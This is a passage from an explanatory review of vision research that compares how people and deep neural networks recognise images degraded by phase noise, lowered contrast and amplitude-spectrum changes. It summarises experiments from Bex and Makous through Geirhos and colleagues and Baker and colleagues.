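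Even for gratings, contrast may not be the whole explanation. Wichmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Tyler and Gorea (1986) in which people judged the position of a grating relative to a thin line. People got better at telling phases apart with longer exposures, even though the experimenters adjusted the grating to be equally easy to detect at every duration.

An edge in a photograph depends on many waves lining up, whereas Burr's pattern has only two waves. Shifting one of them produces another regular pattern, but phase noise adds irregular texture to a photograph. Contrast could therefore explain most of the results with gratings but not the masking that occurs with photographs.

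The tasks also differed in that Burr measured how small a phase change people could notice, while Wichmann's group measured how large a change they could tolerate and still find the animal. Someone may see that a photograph is noisy and still recognise the dog in it, so a 30° threshold for noticing a change is compatible with nearly perfect recognition at ±90°.

### Scrambling one band of frequencies

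Phase noise and loss of contrast came closest to doing equal harm in an experiment that changed only some of the waves in photographs. In *Spatial frequency, phase, and the contrast of natural images*, Bex and Makous (2002) either removed a single octave, a band whose highest frequency is twice its lowest, or randomised its phases. They then measured how much contrast people needed to detect the picture, and how strong its contrast appeared when it was clearly visible.

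Bex and Makous compared randomising the phases within one octave of spatial frequency with removing that octave from the picture. Full randomisation leaves none of the octave's original signal, so removing the octave is the matching loss of contrast. Both changes made pictures harder to detect, most of all when they affected frequencies of about 0.5 to 2 cycles per degree of visual angle. Bex and Makous found no detectable difference between their effects on contrast sensitivity.

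The scrambled octave kept all its energy, but people detected the picture no better than when that octave was missing. Bex and Makous link the loss to the phase structure that creates edges and specularities (bright glints on shiny surfaces). Waves with aligned phases concentrate their contrast in a few places, and scrambling spreads the same contrast over the whole picture, where it is harder to see. Scrambling or removing an octave also lowered the apparent contrast of clearly visible pictures, so changing a picture's phases can make it look weaker even if its measured contrast stays the same.

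This tie doesn't contradict the animal experiment. Detecting a picture only requires noticing that something is there, and near the detection threshold the added texture is too faint to hide much. Wichmann's observers had to identify what was in the picture while strong noise covered it at every frequency. Failing to detect a difference also doesn't prove that the two effects were equal.

### Some photographs survive better than others

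Averages over hundreds of photographs hide large differences between individual photographs. Thomson and colleagues illustrated this with composite pictures whose centre and surround came from different versions of the same photograph. In some composites, only the centre had phase noise, of about ±45°, which leaves 90% of the signal. The centre blended in with its surround for one photograph but stood out for another. Readers could judge these demonstrations by eye, but they were not measurements.

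Their experiment had two observers, who on each trial saw three pictures in turn for 300 milliseconds each. Two of the pictures were fully phase-randomised versions of a photograph, and the observer had to pick out the third, which kept a little of the original phase structure. All three had the same power spectrum, so overall contrast gave no clue. The researchers avoided asking people to spot slight damage to an intact photograph, because one conspicuous feature might have given it away. Their thresholds therefore measure how much structure people need to tell a picture from noise, not how small a phase change they notice in a clean photograph.

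Thomson and colleagues expressed the threshold as the reduction in phase noise below full randomisation, so 0% means ±180° and 100% means no noise. Across 15 photographs, thresholds ranged from around 10% to 45%, equivalent to noise of about ±162° and ±99°, or surviving signals of 0.11 and 0.57. One observer was consistently more sensitive than the other, by about 10 to 15 percentage points, but their thresholds varied similarly across the photographs.

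A single statistic predicted most of this variation. The researchers first gave every frequency the same amplitude, so that the images differed only in phase, and then calculated the kurtosis of the pixel values. This *phase-only kurtosis* is positive for natural photographs and close to zero for phase-randomised ones. Their model observer picks out the less scrambled picture once the statistic has changed by a fixed amount, set separately for each person. Its predictions correlated at 0.93 with the human thresholds. The result fits with Bex and Makous's detection findings, since both suggest that contrast concentrated in a few places is important.

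Thomson and colleagues point out that an image's kurtosis can change a great deal without the image looking very different, and they don't claim that the brain calculates it. They think the result is what one would expect if some cells in the visual cortex respond to the relative phase of different waves and others compare those cells' responses. That would be a form of sensitivity to alignment, as Wichmann's group proposed, but Thomson's experiment did not include faded pictures, so it can't show whether such sensitivity adds anything to masking.

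The differences between photographs also affect how to interpret the accuracy at ±120°. An average of 75% could mean that observers had a moderate chance of success with every pair of pictures, or that they recognised the animal every time in half of the pairs and guessed in the rest. Wichmann and colleagues did not work out which photographs were most affected, but named this as a goal for later research.

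## How much can people tell from the amplitude spectrum alone?

People can tell very little from the amplitude spectrum alone. They can separate a few pairs of scene types whose main orientations differ, such as coasts and tall buildings, but they usually can't name the scene in a fully phase-randomised photograph. Computer classifiers do much better with the same information, which led to a dispute about whether people rely on it too.

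The dispute affects how to interpret any score at ±180°, where observers have only the amplitude spectrum to go by. Wichmann's observers were slightly better than chance at finding the animal at that level. This small advantage reflects ordinary vision if people normally categorise scenes by their amplitudes, but otherwise it may reflect a weak cue that they would ignore in an intact photograph.

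### What a computer can get from it

Most photographs of beaches contain a horizon, which adds to the amplitude of coarse horizontal stripes. Photographs of cities contain more vertical structure, at a wider range of frequencies. Oliva and Torralba (2001), in *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, used these differences to sort photographs into eight categories, including coasts, forests and streets. Their model sorted 86% of them correctly using only the amplitudes of the whole picture. Adding rough information about where each amplitude occurred raised this to 92%, so layout seemed to contribute little.

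In *Statistics of Natural Image Categories*, Torralba and Oliva (2003) extended the idea to objects. They reduced each picture's power spectrum to 16 numbers that capture the main ways spectra differ. These numbers were enough to tell, with about 80% accuracy, whether a picture contained an animal.

Such results show that the spectrum contains useful information, but they don't show that people use it.

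### Faster responses to beaches and cities

In *Image phase or amplitude?*, Guyader, Chauvin and colleagues (2004) argued that people can categorise scenes from the amplitude spectrum alone. They tested whether a brief first picture, called a prime, speeds up the response to a second. The prime appeared for 10 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen and a moving mask. A photograph of a beach or a city then appeared for 20 milliseconds, and 72 observers pressed a button as soon as they recognised the scene they were looking for.

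| Prime | Response time, same scene type | Response time, other scene type | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact photograph | 379 ms | 397 ms | 18 ms |
| Original amplitudes, random phases | 395 ms | 410 ms | 15 ms |
| Original phases, equal amplitudes | 373 ms | 375 ms | 2 ms (not significant) |

A phase-randomised prime therefore helped about as much as an intact one. In a second experiment, with ten observers, the primes included amplitude-phase swaps between beaches and cities. People responded 17 ms faster when the prime's amplitudes came from the same type of scene as the target, even though its phases came from the other type. The advantage disappeared for city photographs whose spectra were strong in both the horizontal and vertical directions.

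Amplitude did produce these effects, but the observers never had to say what the prime showed. They categorised an intact photograph, and a prime full of horizontal streaks could make another horizontal pattern easier to process even if nobody could recognise the prime as a beach. Guyader's group also chose beaches and cities because their spectra are very different, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to other scenes.

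The lack of an effect from phase alone is weak evidence that people don't use phase. Setting all amplitudes equal moves most of a picture's contrast into fine detail, which Loschky and colleagues say becomes increasingly important at exposures of 50 milliseconds or longer. A 10-millisecond prime may be too brief for people to use that detail.

Guyader and colleagues also pointed out that complex cells in the visual cortex are insensitive to phase. But each of these cells responds to only a small part of the picture, so together they still register where each orientation occurs, information that the global amplitude spectrum does not contain.

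### Naming a scrambled scene

People do poorly when they have to categorise the scrambled picture itself. Loschky's group showed 96 students 300 greyscale photographs from ten categories, such as beach, forest, market and street. Each student saw pictures at one of six levels of phase randomisation and judged whether the category label shown after each picture fitted it. Accuracy was 95% for intact photographs but only 50–53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the phases were at least 60% random. Showing these pictures for 200 milliseconds instead of 12 made no difference.

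Randomising phase by 60% still leaves about 25% of the original signal, according to the formula for a plain blend of phases. Phase noise of about ±142° leaves the same amount. Observers were therefore already guessing before all the phase information was gone, and the intact amplitude spectrum didn't help them.

One possible explanation for the conflict with Guyader's results was that people use amplitude only for the simpler distinction between natural and man-made scenes. Loschky and Larson (2008) tested this in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction*, using 256 of Oliva and Torralba's photographs. They showed each picture for 24 milliseconds to 160 students. Half of the students then judged whether one of eight category labels fitted the picture, and the other half judged whether the label "natural" or "man-made" fitted.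 The researchers measured sensitivity as A′, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Pictures | Natural or man-made | Eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Fully phase-randomised | 0.53 | 0.62 |

For an unbiased observer, 0.53 corresponds to about 52% correct and 0.62 to about 57%. People therefore got a little information from the spectrum in the eight-category task. The simpler distinction was easier with intact pictures, as expected, but harder with scrambled ones, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

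The cause seems to be a bias. Scrambled pictures have no sharp edges, and people tended to call them natural whatever they had originally shown. For example, 15 of 16 students called one scrambled tall building natural. Someone who always answers "natural" scores at chance, even if some pictures look slightly more man-made to them than others, so the experiment may underestimate what people can tell from amplitude. Asking which of two scrambled pictures is man-made would be a better test, because the bias would apply to both.

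Loschky and Larson also checked which of the eight categories people could tell apart when the phases were 60% or 100% random. People did well in both directions on only two of the 28 possible pairs: coasts and tall buildings, and open country and tall buildings. They rejected the label "tall building" for 83% of coasts, and "coast" for 72% of tall buildings. With forests and streets, they rejected "street" for 75% of forests but "forest" for only 31% of streets, a gap that mostly reflects the bias towards natural scenes.

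Coasts and tall buildings are almost the same pair as Guyader's beaches and cities, so the two groups' data are compatible. But Guyader's general conclusion doesn't follow, because beaches and cities are one of the few pairs that people can tell apart by amplitude.

Loschky and Larson cite one more result that supports a role for amplitude, from an experiment by Kaping and colleagues (2007). Looking at noise with roughly the spectrum of natural or man-made scenes biased how people then categorised photographs. Like priming, this shows that amplitude can influence how people judge another picture, but it doesn't show that they can categorise a scene by its amplitudes.

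### Scrambled scenes as masks

Researchers can also test whether amplitude matters without asking anyone to identify a scrambled picture. They can show a picture and follow it immediately with a second one, called a mask, which disrupts recognition most when it contains the kind of information the viewer needs. If people recognise a beach by its amplitude spectrum, a mask with the same spectrum should disrupt recognition more than a mask with a different one.

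Loschky and colleagues showed photographs for 12 milliseconds, each followed by a mask for 48 milliseconds. The masks were phase-randomised versions of either the same photograph or scenes from other categories. Accuracy differed by only 1.9 percentage points between the two, within the margin of error. Both kinds of mask reduced accuracy more than white noise did. The general fall of amplitude with frequency, which photographs share, therefore makes a mask more effective, while the differences between categories seem not to matter.

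This result is less decisive than it looks because a mask with the photograph's own spectrum could have two effects that cancel out. It might interfere with the photograph more, but it also repeats any useful information in that spectrum. Loschky's group considered both possibilities.

Edges and layout mattered even at the shortest interval the researchers tested, when viewers might have been relying on amplitude because they had not yet processed any edges. With masks shortened to 12 milliseconds, accuracy was 56% when the masks were intact scenes and 63% when they were scrambled. With longer masks, the two types had seemed equally disruptive at this interval, but accuracy was close to chance with both, which left no room for a difference to appear.

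Loschky, Hansen and colleagues (2010), in *The role of higher order image statistics in masking scene gist recognition*, tested whether intact scenes are stronger masks only because viewers recognise them and get distracted. They used synthetic textures, which copy the edges and contours of a scene but jumble their layout. The textures disrupted recognition more than their own phase-randomised versions, which had the same amplitude spectra. A texture's recognisability explained only 1% of the variation in its effect, so the extra disruption came mainly from the phase structure.

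### Finding animals when all spectra are equal

Full phase randomisation shows whether the amplitude spectrum is *sufficient* for recognition. Power equalisation shows whether it is *necessary*.

Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner (2005), in *Rapid animal detection in natural scenes*, gave 1,476 photographs the same average power spectrum. They showed the original and equalised pictures for 13 to 167 milliseconds, each followed by a noise mask. Every observer needed about 20 to 30 milliseconds to reach 75% accuracy, whichever version they saw. Removing the information behind Torralba and Oliva's 80% accuracy therefore had no clear effect on people's performance.

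The same laboratory confirmed that its own photographs contained this information. *Classification of natural scenes* (2006), a conference poster, describes a linear classifier that sorted 11,000 images into "animal" and "non-animal" by their amplitude spectra. Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2006) then equalised the spectra of 400 images, which reduced the classifier to chance, as intended, but lowered human accuracy only slightly. The images that people had classified better and faster before equalisation were still easier afterwards, so something other than their spectra must have made them easy.

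Wichmann (2010), in *Animal detection in natural scenes*, found that the spectral cue correlates with how easily people classify a picture but doesn't make the picture easier to classify. The paper's explanation is that most animal pictures in commercial photo collections separate the animal from its background. For example, a photographer may focus on a bird and leave the trees behind it blurred, which makes the bird easier to see and also changes the whole picture's spectrum. A classifier trained on such photographs may therefore be detecting how photographers tend to take animal pictures.

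In a thesis covering four experiments, Drewes (2006) concluded that the global amplitude spectrum probably has no dominant role in how people rapidly classify images. That conclusion doesn't rule out a small role. *Rapid visual categorization of natural scene contexts with equalized amplitude spectrum* (Joubert, Rousselet and colleagues, 2009) tested how well people distinguish natural from man-made scenes when the pictures' amplitude spectra are equalised. The results suggest that people may use amplitude to categorise these scenes faster, which fits with the priming effect.

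### Unpleasant scenes with the wrong amplitudes

Amplitude had a larger effect in one experiment on emotional pictures. In *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization*, Rhodes, Ríos and colleagues (2019) used 80 photographs of mutilation, 80 of disgusting things and 160 neutral ones. A classifier that received only the amplitudes at 20 frequencies and four orientations separated mutilation from neutral pictures with 75% accuracy and disgusting from neutral pictures with 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

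The researchers then divided 90 students into three groups. One group saw intact photographs, another saw pictures with amplitudes from a different photograph in the same category, and the third saw pictures with amplitudes from the opposite category. Each picture appeared for 33 milliseconds, followed by a texture mask, and the student judged it aversive or neutral. Both kinds of swap damaged edges about equally, so any difference in judgments between those two groups should come from the category of the amplitudes.

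Both swaps made people far less accurate, which suggests that most of the harm came from the damage to edges. For mutilation, accuracy did not differ significantly between amplitudes from the same category and amplitudes from the opposite one. For disgust it did, and people who saw amplitudes from the opposite category scored significantly below chance. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the picture that supplied the phases, so these people more often chose the category of the picture that supplied the amplitudes.

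Rhodes and colleagues describe the remaining role of amplitude as slight, which fits the results for mutilation pictures but understates the result for disgusting ones. For those, amplitude outweighed phase when people saw the pictures only briefly and with a mask. The effect did not appear in the same people's ratings of pictures shown for 33 milliseconds without a mask. On a nine-point scale where lower numbers mean more unpleasant, disgusting pictures averaged 3.82 with amplitudes from the same category and 3.80 with amplitudes from the opposite category. The intact versions averaged 2.53.

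### Seeing objects in scrambled pictures

People sometimes report seeing objects in fully phase-randomised pictures, and their reports are not entirely random. In *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition*, Levinson, Podvalny and colleagues (2021) showed 25 people pictures of faces, animals, houses and man-made objects at such low contrast that participants recognised only about half of the objects. The researchers mixed in scrambled pictures at the same contrast. After each picture, participants chose one of the four categories and reported whether they had seen an object.

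People reported an object in 28% of the trials with scrambled pictures. In those trials, they chose the category of the original picture 62% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. When they reported no object, they were right 28% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Combining the two groups of trials gives an overall accuracy of roughly 37%.

This is the highest human score relative to chance in any of these experiments with fully scrambled pictures, but it depends on only four images, one for each category. A scrambled face that happened to contain a face-like blob would raise the score every time it appeared. The participants already knew the picture set from earlier tasks, so a vague resemblance to a familiar picture might have been enough for a correct answer. The low contrast probably also encouraged them to see objects, because it made a scrambled picture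 hard to distinguish from a faint real one.

### Where amplitude is a useful cue

Amplitude is most useful to people when they are choosing among a few categories whose spectra differ consistently, especially in orientation. It can also speed up or bias their judgement of a briefly shown picture. It helps little in naming one of many scene types, and people hardly need it to find an animal in a photograph whose phases are intact.

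The score at ±180° therefore depends strongly on the choice of pictures. The same observers will score above chance when the test contrasts coasts with tall buildings, but may not when it contrasts forests with mountains. The score measures how well the amplitude spectra separate the categories and how much of that difference the viewer uses. It isn't evidence of tolerance to phase noise, because none of the original phase structure remains at that level.

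## Do vision models tolerate phase noise and low contrast as people do?

The best current models name objects in images with phase noise or low contrast at least as accurately as people who see the images briefly. Networks from around 2018 did slightly worse than people on these images, and much worse with several other distortions. Like people, models seem to do worse with phase noise than with a matched loss of contrast, so this difference can't be used to distinguish models from people. In one experiment with outlines of animals, however, people and networks reacted in opposite directions.

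### People against three networks

The 2018 paper *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* reports twelve experiments with 82,880 trials in total. In each trial, a person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask for another 200 milliseconds, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or truck. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. The mask limits feedback between areas of the brain, which makes the comparison fairer because the networks process each picture in a single forward pass.

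The three networks, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 narrow classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog. To get an answer in the 16 categories, the researchers added up a network's probabilities for the classes within each category and chose the category with the highest total.

People were slightly more accurate than the networks with phase noise, low contrast and power equalisation. The gap was larger with white noise, blurring, rotation and several other distortions.

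The networks differed from people more in which answers they gave than in accuracy. As the pictures got worse, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks' answers were increasingly concentrated in a few. With phase noise, ResNet-152 mostly answered "dog" or "bird". This may be because the network responds to random texture as it does to fur or feathers, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

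Tolerance of low contrast also varied across networks. In their 2017 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues found that AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people as contrast fell, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, where people were guessing, VGG-16 was still right 17.5% of the time.

### Why low contrast can confuse a network

Apart from rounding errors, fading removes no information, so a network that fails on a faded picture has failed to adjust to its contrast. A simplified network shows how this can happen. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by learned weights w, adds a learned constant b, and replaces any negative result with zero. Measure brightness relative to mid-grey, so that lowering the contrast multiplies the input x by a factor c. The unit's output becomes

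max(0, c · w·x + b) = c · max(0, w·x + b/c)

The same step works in every later layer, so at 5% contrast the network gives the answer it would give at full contrast if all its constants were 20 times as large. If the constants were zero, contrast would not affect the answer. Ordinary constants increasingly outweigh the image as contrast falls, and the network drifts towards the same answer for every image. This fits the growing bias that Geirhos's group observed at low contrast in all three networks they tested.

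The group suggested several remedies: normalising contrast before the first layer, training on pictures with many contrast levels, or building in a form of the gain control that human vision uses. None of these would help much with phase noise, just as gain control doesn't help people much with it.

### Training on the distortion itself

Training mattered more than the design of the network. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* also trained nearly identical networks from scratch, each on a different kind of picture, and tested them all on every distortion. The networks were based on the 50-layer ResNet-50.

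| Viewer | Undamaged greyscale | ±90° phase noise | 5% contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.6% | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| Network trained on clean colour pictures | 87.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Network trained on clean greyscale pictures | 95.6% | 28.3% | 14.2% |
| Network trained on phase noise | 87.8% | 81.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on varied contrast | 94.1% | 31.2% | 89.4% |
| Network trained on blurred pictures | 93.2% | 46.6% | 39.8% |

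The gap between people and the networks trained on clean pictures is much larger here than the "small margin" in the first set of experiments. These networks learned from only about a fifth of ImageNet, which may have made them less robust than the three standard networks. The 23.3% score is therefore a baseline for judging the effect of training, but a poor estimate of how ordinary networks of the time handled phase noise.

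Training on phase noise raised the network's accuracy at ±90° to 81.4%, 24 percentage points above the human score. The photographs must therefore still have contained enough information for at least that accuracy, and people did not use all of it. People might have scored higher with longer viewing or with practice, since unlike the network they had not trained on thousands of phase-noise pictures.

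A network's tolerance of phase noise doesn't predict its tolerance of low contrast, or the reverse. Training on phase noise hardly improved accuracy at 5% contrast, and training on varied contrast improved accuracy under ±90° phase noise by only about 3 percentage points compared with training on clean greyscale pictures.

Only blur training helped considerably with both distortions. Blurring removes fine detail, so the network has to learn from coarse structure. This may make it less easily misled by the random texture that phase noise adds.

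Two further networks learned from all but one of the distortions in the training experiment. One network's training left out white noise, and the other's left out scattered black and white pixels. Both networks scored about 83% with ±90° of phase noise and around 90% at 5% contrast. But each reached only 11–14% on the noise missing from its training, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to people. A network can therefore far exceed human accuracy with phase noise without becoming robust in general.

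### Larger models overtake people

By 2021, people no longer had an accuracy advantage on most of these distortions. For the benchmark in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures and collected 85,120 new human trials from 90 observers. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, several observers saw the same pictures, so errors can also be compared on individual images.

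The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including phase noise, low contrast and power equalisation. People did better on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. Even where models were more accurate, they often got different pictures wrong than people did.

Training set size made the biggest difference. A vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures exceeded average human accuracy across all 17 sets, as did Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, was slightly less accurate than people.

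Other changes to training helped less or did harm. SimCLR models, which learn without labels by matching altered versions of the same picture, were unusually accurate at low contrast, but ordinary labelled training with the same alterations, which included colour changes, worked just as well. Geirhos and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny image changes designed to cause errors. Networks with stronger adversarial training lost more accuracy on randomly degraded pictures.

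More training data may help with low contrast and phase noise for different reasons. The researchers think CLIP's training data probably included many low-contrast pictures. Photographs taken in fog or through dirty glass also have low contrast, so both people and large models have some experience with it. Photographs hardly ever have phase noise across the whole image, so a model that tolerates it without special training has probably learned something more general.

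In results from both 2025 and 2026, people no longer have a general lead over vision models. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that a large, openly available version of CLIP averages 78% accuracy across the 17 sets. That average also includes sketches, rotated pictures and other changes, so we can't tell from it how much phase noise or low contrast contributes.

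One objection is that the large training sets of such models may have included the older distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) addresses this with new synthetic distortions that are unlikely to be in those sets. The best models matched or outperformed people on these too. On one distortion, which changes brightness in a checkerboard pattern, the best model did far better than the best human observer.

### A larger gap with animals and vehicles

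People clearly outperformed convolutional networks in an experiment with only two categories. In *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) asked 14 people whether each of 576 photographs showed an animal or a vehicle. They gave the same task to AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, after adjusting each network to the two categories with 3,130 other photographs.

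The researchers used the weighted mean phase and reported how much weight the random phases could have before accuracy dropped to 80%. The last two columns convert these weights to surviving signal and ±Φ.

| Viewer | Weight of random phases at 80% accuracy | Surviving signal | Equivalent phase noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 0.38 | ±124° |
| DenseNet-201 | 43% | 0.84 | ±58° |
| ResNet-50 | 42% | 0.85 | ±55° |
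| VGG-16 | 37% | 0.91 | ±44° |
| AlexNet | 34% | 0.93 | ±37° |

The conversion shows that the best network needed more than twice as much of the original signal as people did, a difference that is harder to see in the weights of 58% and 43%. The human threshold also fits the animal experiment by Wichmann's group, where two-choice accuracy was at least 75% at ±120°.

This gap seems to conflict with the small margin in the 2018 comparison, which used networks of the same generation. One difference is that people in De Cesarei's experiment saw each picture for 800 milliseconds, four times as long as in the 2018 comparison. Viewing time can affect whether people or models score higher. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), people named everyday objects with 86% accuracy after 50 milliseconds and 92% after 200. Two vision transformers scored slightly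 higher than people at the shorter time and slightly lower at the longer one, although some of these differences were inconclusive. That experiment used unaltered photographs, so it can't show how much extra time helps with phase noise.

The networks also had to learn the two new categories from a few thousand clean pictures, which may have made them less robust. The results don't show which difference between the experiments matters more.

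De Cesarei and colleagues suspected that the networks neglected fine detail because photographs have so little power at high frequencies. Training and testing the networks on pictures with flattened spectra brought them much closer to people when only fine detail was visible, but left their thresholds for phase noise almost unchanged or slightly worse. The networks' weakness with phase noise therefore doesn't come simply from the uneven amplitudes of natural photographs.

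### Comparing the two harms at equal signal

For phase noise of ±90°, the matched contrast loss is a reduction to 64%. But in the 2018 experiments, contrast had to fall to about 5% before people did as badly as they did with this noise. Phase noise therefore did far more harm than the matched contrast loss, as it had in the founding experiment.

The 2021 human data give a second estimate. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used these data to test whether people were above chance at each level of each distortion. Four people judged the pictures at each level. If each of them saw 160 pictures, the reported significance levels correspond roughly to these accuracies:

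| Picture | Signal left | Approximate human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ±90° phase noise | 64% | at least 64% |
| 10% contrast | 10% | 60% |
| ±120° phase noise | 41% | 39% |
| 5% contrast | 5% | 35% |
| ±150° phase noise | 19% | 11% |
| ±180° phase noise | 0% | 10% |

In these data, ±120° of phase noise impaired people's performance about as much as lowering contrast to slightly more than 5%. People therefore needed up to eight times as much signal with phase noise as with low contrast. The 2018 figures for ±90° and 5% contrast are consistent with a ratio of up to 13.

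Both ratios are well above the 1.6 calculated from Wichmann's animal experiment, partly because Wichmann's group started from pictures with halved contrast. Measured against the original contrast, their ratio would be about 3.3, assuming that halving the contrast of a noisy picture does little harm. The 16-category observers also saw each picture for 200 milliseconds instead of 50. The extra time probably helps people see a faint picture, but it does not remove the noise from a scrambled one. The task therefore affects how much worse phase noise is than low contrast, but not which of the two is worse.

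The last two rows of the table also give evidence about the role of the amplitude spectrum. Accuracy at ±180° was low but significantly above chance, so the spectrum helped a little even with 16 categories. Accuracy was hardly any higher at ±150°, which suggests that people could barely use the remaining 19% of the signal. At 1% contrast they were at chance, below their accuracy at ±180°, so the order reverses at the extreme, as in the founding experiment.

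### Models show the same order

VGG-16 was about as accurate as people as contrast fell, while VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of the same design, did a little worse than people with phase noise. Phase noise therefore also harms this family of networks more than a matched loss of contrast does. The network trained on clean colour pictures was less accurate at 5% contrast than with ±90° of phase noise, as people were. Its published scores don't include a contrast near 64%, but its accuracy would have to fall from 87.8% to below 23.3% at that mild reduction for the contrast loss to do more harm than the phase noise.

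Much simpler programs would show this order too. For example, a program could store one example of each object and pick the one that correlates best with the picture it is shown. Lowering the contrast would not change any correlation, because a correlation coefficient does not depend on overall scale. Phase noise of ±90° would reduce the expected correlation with the correct example from 1 to 0.64, and the added noise may resemble a wrong example by chance. The program's accuracy would therefore fall with phase noise but not with lower contrast, although nobody would claim that it sees as people do.

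Any system that adjusts for contrast will tolerate low contrast better than phase noise, whether it relies on outlines, textures or stored examples. This ordering can therefore reveal a model that handles contrast badly, but it can't show that a model uses human cues. The size of each drop in performance is more informative, because two viewers that both find phase noise worse may still differ in how much contrast loss does the same harm as ±90° of phase noise.

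Training can greatly change how well a network tolerates phase noise relative to low contrast. The network trained on varied contrast lost almost no accuracy at 5% contrast, but ±90° of phase noise cut its accuracy to 31.2%. The network trained on phase noise lost only 6 percentage points at ±90° but dropped to 17.1% accuracy at 5% contrast. People fall between these two networks, and a network trained on a suitable mixture of the two distortions might too, whatever cues it had learned.

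An alternative is to match distortions by how hard people find them. Xu and colleagues convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln[a/(1 − a)], which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They then measure how far the average logit lies from that for undamaged pictures, in standard deviations of the undamaged scores:

Δ = (mean logit, distorted − mean logit, undamaged) / standard deviation, undamaged

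For undamaged pictures, the mean logit was 2.14, equivalent to 89% correct, and the standard deviation was 0.28. The 57.4% that people scored at ±90° in 2018 would therefore be a Δ of −6.6, and the 47.6% at 5% contrast would be −8.0. Comparing models at equal Δ shows whether phase noise lowers their accuracy more than other distortions that people find equally difficult. It can't show which distortion does more harm at equal signal, because Δ is based on human accuracy.

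Xu's group used this scale to compare 31 models with people and found that accuracy varied more across distortions in models than in people. A model can therefore match people on one distortion but differ from them on another that people find equally hard.

### Faint patterns and masking in foundation models

A low recognition score could mean that a model can't detect a faint pattern, or that it detects the pattern but misidentifies it. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested detection more directly in 45 models. Most were foundation models, which learn general descriptions of images from very large collections. These included several versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and DINOv2, which is trained on unlabeled images.

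The researchers gave each model two images, such as a plain grey field and the same field with a faint patch of stripes. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can treat as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The difference between the images is the angle between the two arrows divided by 180°, so 0 means no difference. If a model has human-like sensitivity, this number should be about the same for all patterns that people can only just see, and should rise as their contrast increases.

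None of the models the researchers examined in detail matched the human sensitivity curve for faint patterns. People are most sensitive to stripes of about 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle and less sensitive to coarser and finer ones. DINOv2's curve had a similar overall shape, but OpenCLIP responded irregularly across frequencies. The models were generally less sensitive than people to low contrast.

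Model responses were much closer to human responses on masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Those of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly matched the slope of the human data, more closely when the mask was noise than when it was a regular grating.

The first result bears on low contrast and the second on phase noise. If masking causes most of the extra harm that phase noise does to people, phase noise should also do extra harm to models with similar masking. However, Cai and colleagues measured differences between descriptions of simple patterns, and a model may still name an object correctly in a faint photograph even if the description changes only slightly.

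Other researchers have extended contrast tests to multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a sensitivity curve for each model, averaging over 25 wordings of the question at each spatial frequency. The curves differ clearly between models. The wording can also affect the result, so a poor score may reflect the question as well as the model's vision.

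### Animal outlines with scrambled components

People and networks reacted in opposite directions when researchers scrambled the outlines of animals. Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, applied the Fourier transform to the outline of each silhouette instead of to the pixels. If z(t) gives the position reached after travelling a fraction t of the way around the outline, then

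z(t) = Σ cₖ · exp(2πikt)

where the horizontal and vertical coordinates are the real and imaginary parts of z. The components with small k, whether positive or negative, give the overall form of the animal, and those with large k add small features such as ears and claws. Each component has an amplitude, which is the size of its contribution, and a phase, which helps determine where along the outline that contribution produces a bump or a dent.

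In one version of the silhouettes, the researchers removed all components above a chosen frequency, which left a smooth shape. In another, they kept the amplitudes of those components but randomised their phases, so the outline had bumps of the right size in the wrong places. The first change resembles a matched contrast loss and the second resembles phase noise.

The 68 human observers, who sorted the silhouettes into nine kinds of animal, did slightly worse with randomised components than with removed ones, whereas ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, did significantly better with randomised components.

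The networks might have improved simply because very smooth silhouettes look unlike anything in their training. To check this, the researchers made a third version with random phases and standard amplitudes that gave no clue to the animal. The networks did better with these outlines than with the smooth ones, so a more natural appearance did help. But both transformers did better still when the random-phase outlines kept the animal's own amplitudes, so they were using those amplitudes, perhaps as a measure of how bumpy the outline was, even though the bumps were in the wrong places.

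This test comes closer to separating cues than comparing accuracies on photographs does, because the same change helps one kind of viewer and harms the other. Baker and colleagues reported the result in a short conference abstract on only three networks, so it may not hold for newer models. The test also concerns the amplitudes of an outline, which differ from those of the gratings in a picture, so a transformer that benefits from random bumps on a silhouette could still lose accuracy on photographs with phase noise.

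## When phase and amplitude come from different images, which does a model follow?

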